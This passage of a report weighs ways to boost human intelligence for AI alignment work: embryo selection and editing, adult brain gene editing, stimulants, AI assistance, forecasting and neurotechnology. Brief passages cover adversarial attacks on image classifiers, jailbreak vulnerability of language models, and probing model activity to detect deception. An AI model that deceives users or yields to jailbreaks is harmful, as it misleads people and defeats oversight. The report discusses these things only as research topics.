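Every cell carries chemical marks on and around its DNA, called its epigenetic state, that affect which genes are active. The body erases and rewrites many of these marks as it makes eggs and sperm. It marks some genes differently in each, and an embryo needs both patterns to develop normally. Benson-Tilsen calls getting these marks right the main bottleneck, and thinks the final cell might need several dozen to a couple of hundred of them. Nobody has a complete list of the marks that matter or a method for restoring them all.

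Cloning shows what can happen when they are wrong. The scientists who created Dolly the sheep put DNA from adult udder cells into 277 eggs. Only 29 grew into embryos fit to transfer, and one lamb was born. Farmers might accept that success rate, but parents and regulators wouldn't. A method that failed obviously and early would be less dangerous than one that usually produced a healthy-looking baby with a hidden problem.

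*How to Make Superbabies* describes a 2023 paper by Sergiy Velychko and colleagues, who altered one of the proteins used to make stem cells and obtained cells closer to those of a very early embryo. The technique seemed to work in several mammals, including humans. However, no one has used it to make a human baby, and Benson-Tilsen lists this kind of treatment among procedures that might disturb the marks inherited from each parent.

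| Method | Where it stands | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among IVF embryos | On sale | Small and uncertain gain |
| Editing one or two genes in an embryo | Done in human embryos in the laboratory | Mosaic embryos |
| Eggs made from stem cells | Has produced live mice | Epigenetic state of human cells |
| Choosing individual chromosomes | Proposed | Moving chromosomes without breaking them |
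| Repeated selection in the laboratory | Proposed | Triggering meiosis, then the epigenetic state |
| Hundreds of edits in stem cells | Proposed, with the editing tools in wide use | DNA damage, then the epigenetic state |

### Would ten standard deviations of selection add 50 points?

Raising the score by ten standard deviations would raise IQ by far fewer, because the score predicts IQ only weakly. If it explains 12% of the variance, its correlation with IQ is √0.12, or about 0.35. The expected gain is then 10 × 0.35 × 15, or about 52 points, which is the basis for the claim of more than 50. With the 4.9% that Gusev reports within families, the gain is 33 points. The lower figure is fairer for now, because a laboratory can change a child's genes but not the home the parents would provide.

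The difference matters most at the top of the range. If average parents had children with an expected IQ of 150, about one child in four would exceed 160, a level about one person in 30,000 reaches today. With an expected IQ of 133, about one in 30 would. One child in 20,000 would reach the seven-standard-deviation target under the higher estimate, compared with about one in two million under the lower. These calculations assume that IQ follows a bell curve even at levels where nobody has tested this.

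They also assume that the score still predicts accurately far from the average. Researchers estimated each variant's effect in people whose scores mostly lay within three or four standard deviations of the average, and no human genome has ever scored ten standard deviations above it. A linear score assumes that each variant adds the same amount regardless of the rest of the genome, which can be a good approximation near the average but fail badly far from it.

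*How to Make Superbabies* defends the assumption with the example of chickens, which breeders have made about 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors, mostly by combining variants that already existed. This is good evidence that a trait can change a great deal. But breeders worked over many generations, and in each one they could see which birds did well and breed from those. A laboratory that selected cells ten times in a dish would get no such information until the child was born. Modern broiler chickens are also not very healthy, although the essay is right that breeders never made health a priority. The essay recommends keeping the first enhanced children close to the natural human range.

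A cautious programme would start with a gain of perhaps ten IQ points, follow the children, and try for a larger gain in later children if the first were well. Each step would take years, because intelligence tests mean little in babies. The programme could easily need a second generation, and there is little time for that before the work on AI safety is needed.

Side effects are another worry. Evolution had a long time to make people more intelligent, so if higher intelligence were easy to evolve and had no drawbacks, people would probably already have it. Benson-Tilsen replies that evolution never removes all slightly harmful mutations, and that a brain's higher energy use is no longer much of a disadvantage when food is plentiful. In the comments on *New cause area*, his 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he also answers readers who feared that selecting for IQ would produce unhappy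 or antisocial people. He says that IQ has a slight positive correlation with autism, of about 0.2, and tends to correlate negatively with other psychiatric conditions.

That is reassuring for small changes. But if effects add up, any side effect of a 5.7-point gain would be about nine times larger with a 50-point gain. Parents could select against known risks at the same time, and Benson-Tilsen shows that this would reduce the IQ gain surprisingly little. Selection on different traits combines by Pythagoras's theorem, so five standard deviations of selection give 5² = 25 units to divide among them. With a correlation of 0.4 between the genetic score and IQ, using all 25 units on IQ adds 30 points. Using 16 still adds 24 points, and leaves three units for each of three diseases. However, parents could select only against risks that somebody has measured and built a score for, and extreme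 selection might create others.

The gains would also be unequal. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* explains that scores predict best in people who resemble those in the original studies. If scores correlated half as strongly with the trait in another population, families in that population would get half the benefit from the same procedure at the same price. Benson-Tilsen agrees that researchers need more data before everyone could benefit fully.

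### Who is building it, and what it might cost

Embryo screening in the United States already includes some prediction of intelligence. Nucleus Genomics, founded in 2021, screens IVF embryos for disease and for genes linked to height and IQ. According to The New York Times, geneticists have criticised its IQ predictions as inaccurate. The company will fund the next stage of Egli's editing research, since the federal government doesn't pay for research on human embryos.

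A small group of start-ups is pursuing embryo editing, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (April 2026). Preventive, whose investors include Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, says it wants to correct devastating genetic conditions. Bootstrap Bio openly promotes editing for intelligence. Manhattan Genomics closed in March after a dispute between its founders, one of whom started a similar company, Origin Genomics.

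None of these companies can legally start a pregnancy with an edited embryo in the United States. For about ten years, Congress has included the Aderholt Amendment in its annual spending bills, which bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial of such a pregnancy. Many other countries also prohibit these pregnancies. In China, He Jiankui went to prison after using CRISPR on embryos that became twin girls, born in 2018. Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. The restrictions on editing don't stop American companies from selling tests that rank unedited embryos.

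Preventive's co-founder Lucas Harrington estimated in 2024 that editing an embryo could itself cost as little as a few thousand dollars. The $100,000 estimate for repeated selection is a better guide to the cost of the strong version. At that price, a thousand children would cost $100 million. About 240 of them would have an IQ above 160 if the gain were 50 points, and about 30 would if it were 33 points. Parents might pay some or all of this. The children would later work for ordinary salaries, whereas emulated researchers would cost far more per hour on today's hardware.

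The sum leaves out the research needed to make the method work. Benson-Tilsen thinks that research would cost much less than a Manhattan Project. The original cost about $2 billion in the 1940s and would cost tens of billions now, so his comparison sets only a loose upper limit. The list of useful projects is more concrete: mapping the epigenetic marks in healthy eggs and sperm, learning to grow human eggs in ovarian tissue, and building a primate centre to check that new methods produce healthy offspring. Each could produce results that fertility doctors would want whatever happens with AI.

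### The years that money cannot shorten

Estimates of when even simple embryo editing will be ready vary widely. The biologist Max Berry told a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that a well-funded team could probably do it abroad within 12 to 24 months. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who now advises Preventive, estimated three to five years. Three professional societies for gene and cell therapy wrote that understanding the risks would take much more than a decade. Berry and the societies could both be right, because he was estimating the time needed to make an attempt and they were estimating the time needed to know it was safe.

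All of those estimates are for a small number of edits. If a laboratory solved the epigenetic problem within five years and started pregnancies at once, without waiting for long-term animal studies, the first children would be born in about 2032. If the most gifted began to contribute at 15 to 20, they would do so between 2047 and 2052, about when Schons optimistically expects the first human emulation. Researchers more usually start at 20 to 25, and a responsible safety programme would add years before the first birth.

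AI could speed up the cell biology, but the children would still take as long to grow up. Children from ordinary embryo selection will grow up sooner, since Heliospect began offering it in about 2023, but their expected advantage is only a few IQ points. Editing the genes of adults would avoid the wait, though probably with a weaker effect. Strong reprogenetics would bring help in the 2050s, so whether it is worth funding now depends on how likely people are to delay AGI until then.

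### Parents, children and the purpose of the plan

Supporters base their case on parental choice. Parents already choose partners, sperm donors and schools with their children's future in mind, and many would like to spare a child a serious disease. Genetic selection or editing could serve both purposes. Benson-Tilsen wants the technology to be cheap and open to everyone, without any state deciding which traits are good. He contrasts this with eugenics, in which governments pressed people to have or not have children for the supposed benefit of society.

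Embryo testing weakens the medical case for editing. If only some of a couple's embryos carry a harmful gene, the couple can test them and implant one without it. Undark cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen US births a year are to couples who would almost certainly pass one of 19 single-gene disorders to every embryo. Berry concluded that editing embryos makes sense only for enhancement.

Common diseases such as diabetes affect many more families, but the evidence for screening embryos for them is thin. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls screening embryos with polygenic scores experimental and notes that most of the data come from models, not from children. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, a September 2026 study of breast cancer scores, found mostly modest differences between a couple's embryos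 and advised against using the scores on their own.

Critics doubt that enhancement would remain a free choice. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, expects many parents to use it reluctantly because others are using it. He imagines a parent who has suffered racial discrimination and feels obliged to change a future child's skin colour. One reply to Benson-Tilsen's post points out that inventors don't control what governments do with a technology, and that groups who have considered others genetically inferior have often treated them terribly. Benson-Tilsen answers that enhanced children would vary too much to form a distinct class, and that wide access would help. But wide access would require affordable prices and genetic scores that work for every ancestry, and neither is in place. Several participants also told Undark that a blogger known for promoting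 race science attended the Berkeley meeting, which adds to suspicion of the movement.

Children can't consent to genetic selection or editing, but they can't consent to ordinary conception either. A child chosen from ten embryos would not have existed without that choice, so it is hard to say that the choice wronged her. Editing is different because an error could injure a child who would otherwise have been healthy, and she could pass the error on to her own children. Repeated selection is closer to editing because an epigenetic fault would come from the procedure rather than chance.

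Using reprogenetics for AI safety creates a problem because it gives people other than the parents a reason to want these children. Benson-Tilsen warns that the possible benefit to humanity must never become a reason to pressure parents. The children would also have to be free to choose their own work, and a brilliant twenty-year-old might prefer to write music or join a company racing to build AGI. Reprogenetics could therefore increase the number of people able to work on alignment, but we can't count on any of them to do it.

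## Can adults and groups be made better at hard problems without brain implants?

Improving the thinking of adults who already work on alignment could help decades sooner than reprogenetics, which requires waiting for children to grow up. The most ambitious proposal is to edit genes in adult brain cells, which is still speculative. Research groups can already use stimulants, AI assistants and forecasting exercises. These can help people work longer, write code faster or judge probabilities better, but there is little evidence that they improve the open-ended conceptual thinking that alignment seems to need most.

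### Editing genes in an adult brain

The best-known plan comes from two pseudonymous writers on the forum LessWrong, GeneSmith and Kman (2023), in *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*. They wanted to make alignment researchers smarter before AGI arrives, and doubted that embryo selection would be quick enough. Their treatment would work as follows:

1. A laboratory fills tiny bubbles of fat, like those in some COVID vaccines, with mRNA instructions for building a gene editor. It adds guide molecules that lead the editor to chosen places in the DNA.
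2. A doctor injects the bubbles into a vein. Most would normally get stuck in the liver, so the laboratory coats them with a molecule that helps them cross from the blood into the brain.
3. Brain cells absorb the bubbles and build the editor, which rewrites the targeted letters of DNA.
4. The doctor repeats the treatment, perhaps adding 100 edits each time, for as long as the patient's immune system tolerates it.

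The gene editors would have to reach most of the brain's roughly 200 billion cells. The largest number of different edits that GeneSmith and Kman found in one human cell was 31 with base editors, and only three with the more versatile prime editors. Those cells were growing in a dish and were of an unusually easy type to edit. The specialists they consulted were most sceptical about getting the editors into the brain and making the many edits needed in each cell.

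Even if delivery worked, an adult would gain much less than an embryo. GeneSmith and Kman estimate the remaining share of the benefit by multiplying five factors:

share left = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.21

The first factor is the proportion of edits that succeed in an average cell. The second is how much of a variant's effect remains when the edit is made in an adult. The others allow for variants that editors can't reach, variants that are unsafe to target, and accidental damage. With the genetic data available in 2023, they calculated that perfect edits in an embryo would add at most about 30 IQ points, so an adult would gain about six. If three million people contributed their DNA and test scores, the model predicts more than 100 points from 2,500 edits, but only by assuming that small effects keep adding up far beyond the normal human range.

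The second factor is the weakest. Geneticists estimate a variant's effect by comparing people who have carried it since conception, and some genes act mostly before birth. The activity of one gene in young, migrating neurons falls about 80-fold between the second trimester and age 27. Genes involved in synapses and in the insulation of nerve fibres stay active throughout life, which is one reason GeneSmith and Kman guess that half the effect would remain. But a gene that is active in an adult can still have had its main effect on intelligence years earlier, while the brain was forming its connections. One LessWrong reviewer put the remaining share at perhaps 1% to 20%, which would reduce the six points to between about 0.1 and 2.5.

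Researchers could test the method by editing the genes of adult cows and seeing whether their milk yield changed, since breeders already have good genetic scores for milk production. GeneSmith and Kman planned to do this after work on cells and mice. They budgeted about $795,000 for the first year and gave themselves a 10% chance of having something ready for human testing within five years, by the end of 2028. They did not think the project was more important than working on alignment directly.

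By 2025 GeneSmith and Kman were concentrating on embryos. *How to Make Superbabies* describes a plan to raise $8 million and make dozens to hundreds of edits in stem cells. The start-up Bootstrap Bio also moved from adults to reproductive cells, according to Alexander and Swetlitz (2025), in *'Superbabies' Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push*. These changes don't prove that adult editing can't work, but GeneSmith and Kman were willing to give up speed, the main advantage of their original plan. They did so even though the essay on embryos gives a greater than 50% chance that AI takes over before the first enhanced children grow up.

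Benson-Tilsen doubts that any powerful method for adults would arrive sooner than reprogenetics. In his overview of the field, he optimistically caps the gain from gene editing in adults at two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. His *FAQ* on whether AGI will come too soon for reprogenetics points out that geneticists can learn from the billions of people already alive, while someone testing a new treatment on an adult brain might wait a year for a single data point. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe but reveal little about human intelligence. He expects the work to take decades without a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which he would probably join.

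### Stimulants and harder puzzles

Healthy people take prescription stimulants hoping to work better. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) tested three of these drugs on people solving the knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry.

Suppose the bag holds 10 kilograms. One item weighs 6 kilograms and is worth $66, and two others weigh 5 kilograms and are worth $50 each. Choosing the item with the most value per kilogram yields $66 and leaves too little room for either of the others. The two lighter items fit together and are worth $100. With more items, the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to check one by one, so a good solver needs a systematic approach.

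In a double-blind trial, 40 adults aged 18 to 35 each took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo in separate sessions at least a week apart. In each session they tried eight problems twice, with up to four minutes per attempt.

Methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine made people try harder. They spent about 29 seconds longer on a problem with methylphenidate and 19 seconds longer with dextroamphetamine, and moved more items in and out of the bag. Modafinil's effects on effort were smaller and not statistically significant. But people solved about half the problems overall, the drugs didn't significantly improve that rate, and the average value of their answers fell slightly with the drugs. Each move gained less value under all three drugs, a drop as large as if the problems had become 1.5 steps harder on a scale from 0 to 4.

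People who made better moves than average on the placebo tended to make worse ones than average on a drug, and vice versa. Bowman and colleagues attribute this to a more random search, because the first full bag people packed on a drug had less in common with the best possible one. If the same happens in research, the drugs would be least useful to people whose thinking was already most productive. That is a large inference from 40 volunteers who took single, fairly high doses and did a bag-packing task that is not much like alignment research.

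A chess experiment gave a somewhat better result. Franke and colleagues (2017), in *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess*, had 39 players compete against a computer. On the drugs, the players thought for longer and lost more games by running out of time. With those losses excluded, methylphenidate and modafinil both improved their scores. Researchers seldom work against a clock, so the scores without those losses may be the fairer comparison for them. But time pressure can't explain the knapsack results, because only about 1% of the knapsack attempts reached the time limit.

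The clearest benefit of stimulants is to memory. A meta-analysis cited in *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* found that methylphenidate helped memory somewhat but did not significantly improve attention or the control of thought and action. According to *The impact of neuroscience on society*, amphetamine and methylphenidate help mainly when people have to recall material after a delay. That could be useful to someone learning a new field, but both drugs carry a risk of abuse.

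Stimulating the brain through the scalp can also have mixed effects. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment in which weak currents over one brain area helped people learn numerical material but made their use of it less automatic. Stimulating a different area had the opposite effects.

### Brain training and schooling

Working-memory training usually means playing a computer game that gets harder as the player improves. In the n-back task, for example, the player watches a sequence of positions on a screen and presses a key whenever the current one matches the position two, three or more steps earlier. Players get a lot better at the game. *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (Au et al., 2015) combined 20 studies and estimated that the training also raised reasoning scores by the equivalent of three to four IQ points.

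Much of that gain may come from the choice of comparison group. In some studies the controls did nothing, so the trained group could have done better because it expected to or was more motivated. *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) examined 145 comparisons and found no convincing improvement in reasoning when the controls also did a demanding activity. Better scores on a memory game are therefore poor evidence that a person will think better about anything else.

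School has a more reliable effect. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education adds one to five IQ points. Some of the evidence comes from reforms that kept pupils in school longer. Comparing pupils before and after these reforms avoids the problem that cleverer pupils may choose to stay longer. It is less clear whether education raises general ability or narrower skills that intelligence tests measure. The evidence also comes mostly from children and teenagers, so it doesn't show that another year of classes would do the same for a 35-year-old with a doctorate. Paying her to study for 2,000 hours at $150 an hour, the rate human researchers received in the alignment contest described earlier, would cost $300,000.

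### Working with AI

AI might be the easiest way to help a researcher, since it adds abilities without changing her brain. It's important to check whether she does better with AI than alone. It's also important to check whether she and the AI together do better than the AI alone, because otherwise she is adding nothing.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In another, on classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. People in the bird experiment, who were better than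 the AI, seemed to know when to overrule it.

Most of those systems were much weaker than current models, so the averages are mainly of historical interest, but the pattern may last longer. The AI agents that wrote two rejected research papers handled the engineering well but chose research directions badly, and a good researcher could supply the judgement they lacked. If AI judgement becomes better than hers, her interventions could make the results worse, although people might still want her there for safety.

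Later trials show why output and judgement need separate measures. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 to some of 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited the model, those consultants worked 25% faster and produced answers that graders rated about 40% better. On a business problem chosen because the model tended to get it wrong, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than consultants without it, apparently because its fluent wrong answers misled them.

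In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a 2025 trial by some of the same researchers, 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas. Individuals with AI did about as well as two-person teams without it. That is a substantial gain in output, but it is based on experts' ratings of the ideas rather than on whether the products later succeeded.

Software developers can misjudge how much AI helps them. METR's 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks. The 16 developers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. In February 2026, METR estimated that returning developers with newer tools were about 18% faster, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. It considered this estimate unreliable too, because many developers kept tasks out of the trial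 that they didn't want to do without AI. The tools have probably improved enough to save time, but researchers' own reports that AI has made them more productive are not good evidence of it.

AI can also leave people knowing less about their own work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others, and they were not significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to learn more than those who let it write the code. This matters for alignment because people can't supervise AI research they don't understand.

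### Forecasting and group discussion

Forecasting is one kind of judgement that researchers can score. They usually use the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

A forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives 70% to an event that happens scores 0.09, and someone who gives 90% scores 0.01. Lower scores are better, and being routinely too confident or too timid raises a forecaster's average over many questions.

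Between 2011 and 2015, an American intelligence agency ran a tournament in forecasting world events. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Chang and colleagues (2016) report that roughly an hour of training improved Brier scores, a measure of forecasting accuracy, by 6% to 11% over the following year. The training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner (2015) report that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals.

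AI assistants can also help. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger et al., 2024), some of the 991 participants used a chatbot instructed to reason like an expert forecaster. Their forecasts were about a quarter more accurate than those of a control group, which used a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts. A second chatbot, instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates, helped by a similar amount, so some of the gain may have come from moving towards the chatbot's forecasts rather than from reasoning better.

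Discussion works especially well when one person can show the others that an answer is right. Moshman and Geil (1998), in *Collaborative Reasoning*, used a puzzle with four cards that each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides might be E, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. The answer is E and 7, but most people pick E and 4. Only 9% of people working alone solved the puzzle, compared with 75% of small groups.

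Group discussion can also improve estimates. Navajas and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, asked 5,180 people general-knowledge questions at a live event. The average answer from four groups of five was more accurate than the average of everyone's separate guesses.

The hardest questions in alignment rarely have answers that can be demonstrated in this way. For four months in 2022, Karger and colleagues had experts and proven forecasters debate threats to humanity, with rewards for persuasive arguments (*Forecasting Existential Risks*, 2023). The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median top forecaster gave 0.38%. Few people changed their minds much. The forecasters may have the better estimate, or their skill on questions about next year may not carry over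 to the end of the century, and nobody can score the answers in time to find out.

AI can help a divided group agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that wrote statements summarising a group's shared position. Participants preferred these to a human mediator's statements 56% of the time. But a group can agree and still be wrong, so a safety team would want to check its conclusions separately.

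The table compares the methods. The prices for drugs and AI are approximate, and the last column is a judgement based on the evidence above.

| Method | Cost per person | Time to effect | Size of effect | Does it reach the thinking alignment needs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult gene editing | Unknown; a cancer therapy that adds one gene costs $0.5–1 million | Years to decades | About 6 IQ points on the proposal's assumptions, under 3 on a sceptic's | Probably, if it raised general intelligence |
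| Stimulants | A few dollars a dose | Hours | More effort but worse moves on hard puzzles; better delayed recall | Probably not |
| Working-memory training | Tens of hours | Weeks | Close to zero on reasoning tests with active controls | No |
| Extra schooling | About $300,000 of a researcher's time per year | A year or more | 1–5 IQ points per year, in young people | Unclear for people with advanced degrees |
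| AI assistance | $20–200 a month | Days | From 19% slower to moderately faster in software trials | Helps with coding and drafting; can harm judgement |
| Forecasting training | About an hour | Immediate | 6–11% better scores | Partly, on questions that resolve soon |
| Group discussion | A few hours | The same day | 9% to 75% correct on one logic puzzle | Mostly where someone can demonstrate the answer |

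### Are small gains worth pursuing?

Supporters of modest improvements argue that researchers can use them now and might then find further improvements sooner. Small gains across a society could also improve how people govern AI. If ten separate improvements each made researchers 5% more productive, researchers would be about 63% more productive overall (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

Benson-Tilsen doubts that the gains would multiply like this. Many weak methods work the same way, such as by increasing alertness, and taking more stimulants eventually makes people perform worse. Most also improve focus or energy without improving general intelligence. He thinks a method that clearly raised general intelligence could probably be made much stronger, so scientists might as well aim for the strong version from the start.

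He calculates that if 10% of people used a method that added half a standard deviation, or 7.5 IQ points, the number of people with an IQ above 160 would rise by a factor of about 1.6. If only 1% used a method that added three standard deviations, the number would rise about fiftyfold. He concludes that, very roughly, a weak method needs a hundred times as many users to have the same effect at the top of the IQ range.

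That calculation is correct, but it compares two methods that adults don't have. Benson-Tilsen accepts that no current method realistically adds half a standard deviation on average, and the strong one might come after AGI. The calculation also counts only people above a very high threshold, which makes sense if alignment depends on an insight that hardly anyone alive could have. If the field mostly needs more careful work of the kind people already do, making 1,000 researchers 5% more productive is like hiring 50 more, which would cost $15 million a year at $300,000 each.

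He also objects that weak methods distract from strong ones. He would rather have five scientists working on strong amplification than four, with the other giving people piracetam, a supposed memory drug. Small effects are also hard to measure, because people improve at IQ tests with practice and volunteers may fool themselves about a treatment they like. Yet he encourages people to try to prove him wrong, and suspects that a determined search would find something. He concedes that early gains from an adult method would reach the scientists working on amplification much sooner than early gains from reprogenetics would.

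The objection applies most strongly to spending a scientific career on a new drug or brain-training game, and only weakly to forecasting practice, which already has a scoring rule and takes nobody away from stem-cell research. Training 1,000 alignment researchers for an hour each would cost about $150,000 of their time, and their employers could check within a year whether their forecasts had improved.

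## What can neurotechnology short of emulation offer?

Neurotechnology ranges from antidepressants to brain implants. Its supporters hope it can make AI safer by showing engineers how brains produce sensible behaviour, or that it can make people more capable. Either could happen long before anyone emulates a whole brain. So far, implants have let paralysed people move a cursor about as fast as other people do with a mouse. Brain recordings have made small image-recognition networks harder to fool, but neither result has yet made a leading AI system safer.

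### The case for reading brains

*Cause Area* (Cvitkovic, 2022) starts from a shortage of data on what people value. AI developers rely mostly on what people say, and people often misjudge their own reasons and happiness. A brain recording might pick up a moral judgement before the person has put it into words or found an excuse for it. If she also wore smart glasses, the developers would know what she was judging.

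He also suggests that an AI might be better aligned if it worked partly like a brain, even if it copied no particular person. It might also be easier to check, because researchers could ask a person and the AI the same moral question and compare the steps each took to answer it.

His most ambitious proposal short of emulation is a "moral parliament" of models, each trained to predict one person's moral judgements. An advanced AI could consult them far faster than it could consult the people. For this to work, the models' errors must be smaller than the differences between people. If people rating an action from 0 to 10 typically differ by two points, models with a typical error of half a point would preserve most of the disagreement. With a typical error of four points, the differences between the models would mainly reflect prediction errors.

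Cvitkovic estimated that, with a concerted effort, tools already in development could help AI safety in 10 to 20 years, or between 2032 and 2042. That is sooner than Schons expects a human emulation. The work would also take few people away from other safety research, since it mostly needs neurobiologists and medical engineers. But in his history of the field, Cvitkovic puts the average time from a first demonstration in humans to wide adoption at about 30 years, and says that less than ten years would be unprecedented.

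At a two-hour workshop described in *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, 16 researchers and specialists ranked six ways of using neurotechnology for alignment. They expected the most helpful approaches to be the least feasible and the slowest to develop. These were quick group judgements, but they suggest that the main weakness of the case for neurotechnology is that the parts that could be ready soon may not do much for alignment.

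### Copying the way brains see

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, assess eight proposals in far more technical detail. They want to find the particular abilities that make people safe and give those to AI, rather than copy human nature with all its flaws.

The proposal with the most evidence concerns perception. By changing an image too slightly for a person to notice, an attacker can make a network label a chihuahua as a microwave. Human vision is much harder to fool in this way, so engineers could try to copy whatever makes it robust. They would begin with a sensory digital twin, a network that predicts how an animal's neurons respond to what it sees:

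1. Researchers show an animal thousands of images and record its neurons.
2. They train a shared network, called the core, to turn each image into a set of features. A separate readout for each neuron combines the features to predict how strongly that neuron responds.
3. They test the predictions on new images.
4. They study the core to find out how it represents images, and build the same representations into an AI system.

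Mineault and colleagues pooled ten studies and found that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve:

share of explainable variation predicted = σ( a × log(recording time) + c )

As before, σ keeps the result between 0 and 1, while a and c depend on the species and brain area. The curves imply that predicting 80% of the explainable variation takes about 3 hours of recording in a monkey's primary visual cortex, 8 hours in a mouse's, and 26 hours in V4, a later visual area in monkeys. Current probes can record the 3 hours in a single session. The core needs far more data than the readouts, but researchers can pool recordings from many animals to train it. In one study, a core trained on eight mice needed 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse to reach performance that would otherwise have taken 76 minutes.

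These figures are for predicting responses to images much like those in the training set. They don't show that a twin inherits the animal's robustness, and Mineault and colleagues knew of no direct test of that. The team found four studies that used recordings from 102 to about 8,000 neurons to shape ordinary image classifiers. Accuracy on corrupted or deliberately misleading images rose by 9% to 37%.

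Most of those comparisons were with networks that had no defence. The standard defence, adversarial training, trains a network on misleading images. To compare this with learning from brain activity, Mineault and colleagues used a robust network as a stand-in for the brain and had it teach student networks a simple artificial task. With the least training data, students that saw only the right answers scored 45% under attack. Students that also matched the teacher's internal activity scored 62%, and those given adversarial training scored 68%. Combining the two methods added at most one more percentage point.

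Even a one-point improvement can be worthwhile, because the researchers estimate that achieving it otherwise would take about twice the computing power. But in a second experiment, the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared as they added noise to the teacher's activity. Real brain recordings are noisy. A digital twin might average out some of the noise, but the researchers see only a narrow direct path from brain data to more robust AI.

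Language models are similarly vulnerable to jailbreaks. Monkeys can't supply the data to fix this, since researchers would need recordings of people recognising and resisting a manipulative request.

### Training language models on brain scans

Researchers can train language models on brain scans of people reading or listening to stories. They give the model the same story and adjust it until its internal activity predicts the scan better. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* reports early evidence that this "brain-tuning" makes language models more similar to the brain. But the aim is to build better models for neuroscience, and a model can become more brain-like without becoming more honest.

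One project aimed closer to alignment by fine-tuning language models on brain scans of people making moral judgements. In a discussion of the paper, *Inducing human-like biases in moral reasoning LMs*, the researchers said that the fine-tuned models matched the scans no better than the originals did. This was a first attempt, and its failure doesn't rule out the approach. But if training doesn't make a model match brain data better, there is no reason to expect the model to pick up human values from that data.

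Functional MRI, the usual scanning method, may be too coarse for this purpose. It measures blood flow about once a second, and each point in the image averages over tens of thousands of neurons. Mineault and colleagues note that many different models can fit such data equally well. A good score on Brain-Score, a platform described in *How AI Models Are Helping to Understand and Control the Brain* (Quanta Magazine, 2025), is therefore weak evidence that a model reaches its answers as people do.

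*How might neurotechnology impact AI safety for good or for ill?* (Bain, McCay and Singh, 2026) discusses the idea that wider use of neurotechnology will produce data for better brain models, which AI researchers could then use. The implant company Neuralink already has more than 50,000 hours of recordings from its participants, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. In one experiment, the company moved a decoder from one participant to another with 99% of its settings unchanged, and it outperformed the decoder the second participant had been using. But these recordings come mainly from brain areas that control movement, so while they are good for learning how someone moves a cursor, they are probably poor data for learning what she thinks is right.

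Schons first worked on emulation because he hoped that putting thought and behaviour from brains directly into AI models would bring the models closer to human values. He is now less certain that it would.

### Borrowing methods, designs and drives

Neuroscience can also contribute ideas without any new brain data. Neuroscientists have long studied what single neurons respond to, and more recently patterns across large populations of them. AI researchers study artificial networks in both ways. To look for deception, for example, they can record a model's internal activity during true and false answers, find the pattern that best separates the two, and watch for it later. This costs little because, unlike neuroscientists studying a person, they can read every unit in a model and repeat any run exactly.

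One argument for studying the brain comes from a discussion of Cvitkovic's essay *Neurotechnology is critical for AI alignment*. To find out whether a model performs some human mental operation, researchers must first define the operation, and the best way to check their definition is to test it in people. One reader replied that safety may not need the human concept. A model might give a false answer because it believes something else, or because it is playing a character who would say it. A detector based on human lying could miss the second case, even though the user would be misled in both. The reply seems right where researchers can recognise the bad behaviour when they see it. The human definition would be more useful for catching a model that intends to deceive but hasn't yet done so.

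Mineault and colleagues also consider AI built on models of human reasoning. These programs state possible explanations, such as what another person wants or believes, and update the probability of each with new evidence. Engineers could inspect the explanations, much as Bengio hopes to do with Scientist AI. The difficulty is scale, since researchers have mostly tested such programs on small problems. The roadmap suggests combining them with large AI models, but then engineers would have to check that the stated explanation is the one that determines the system's behaviour.

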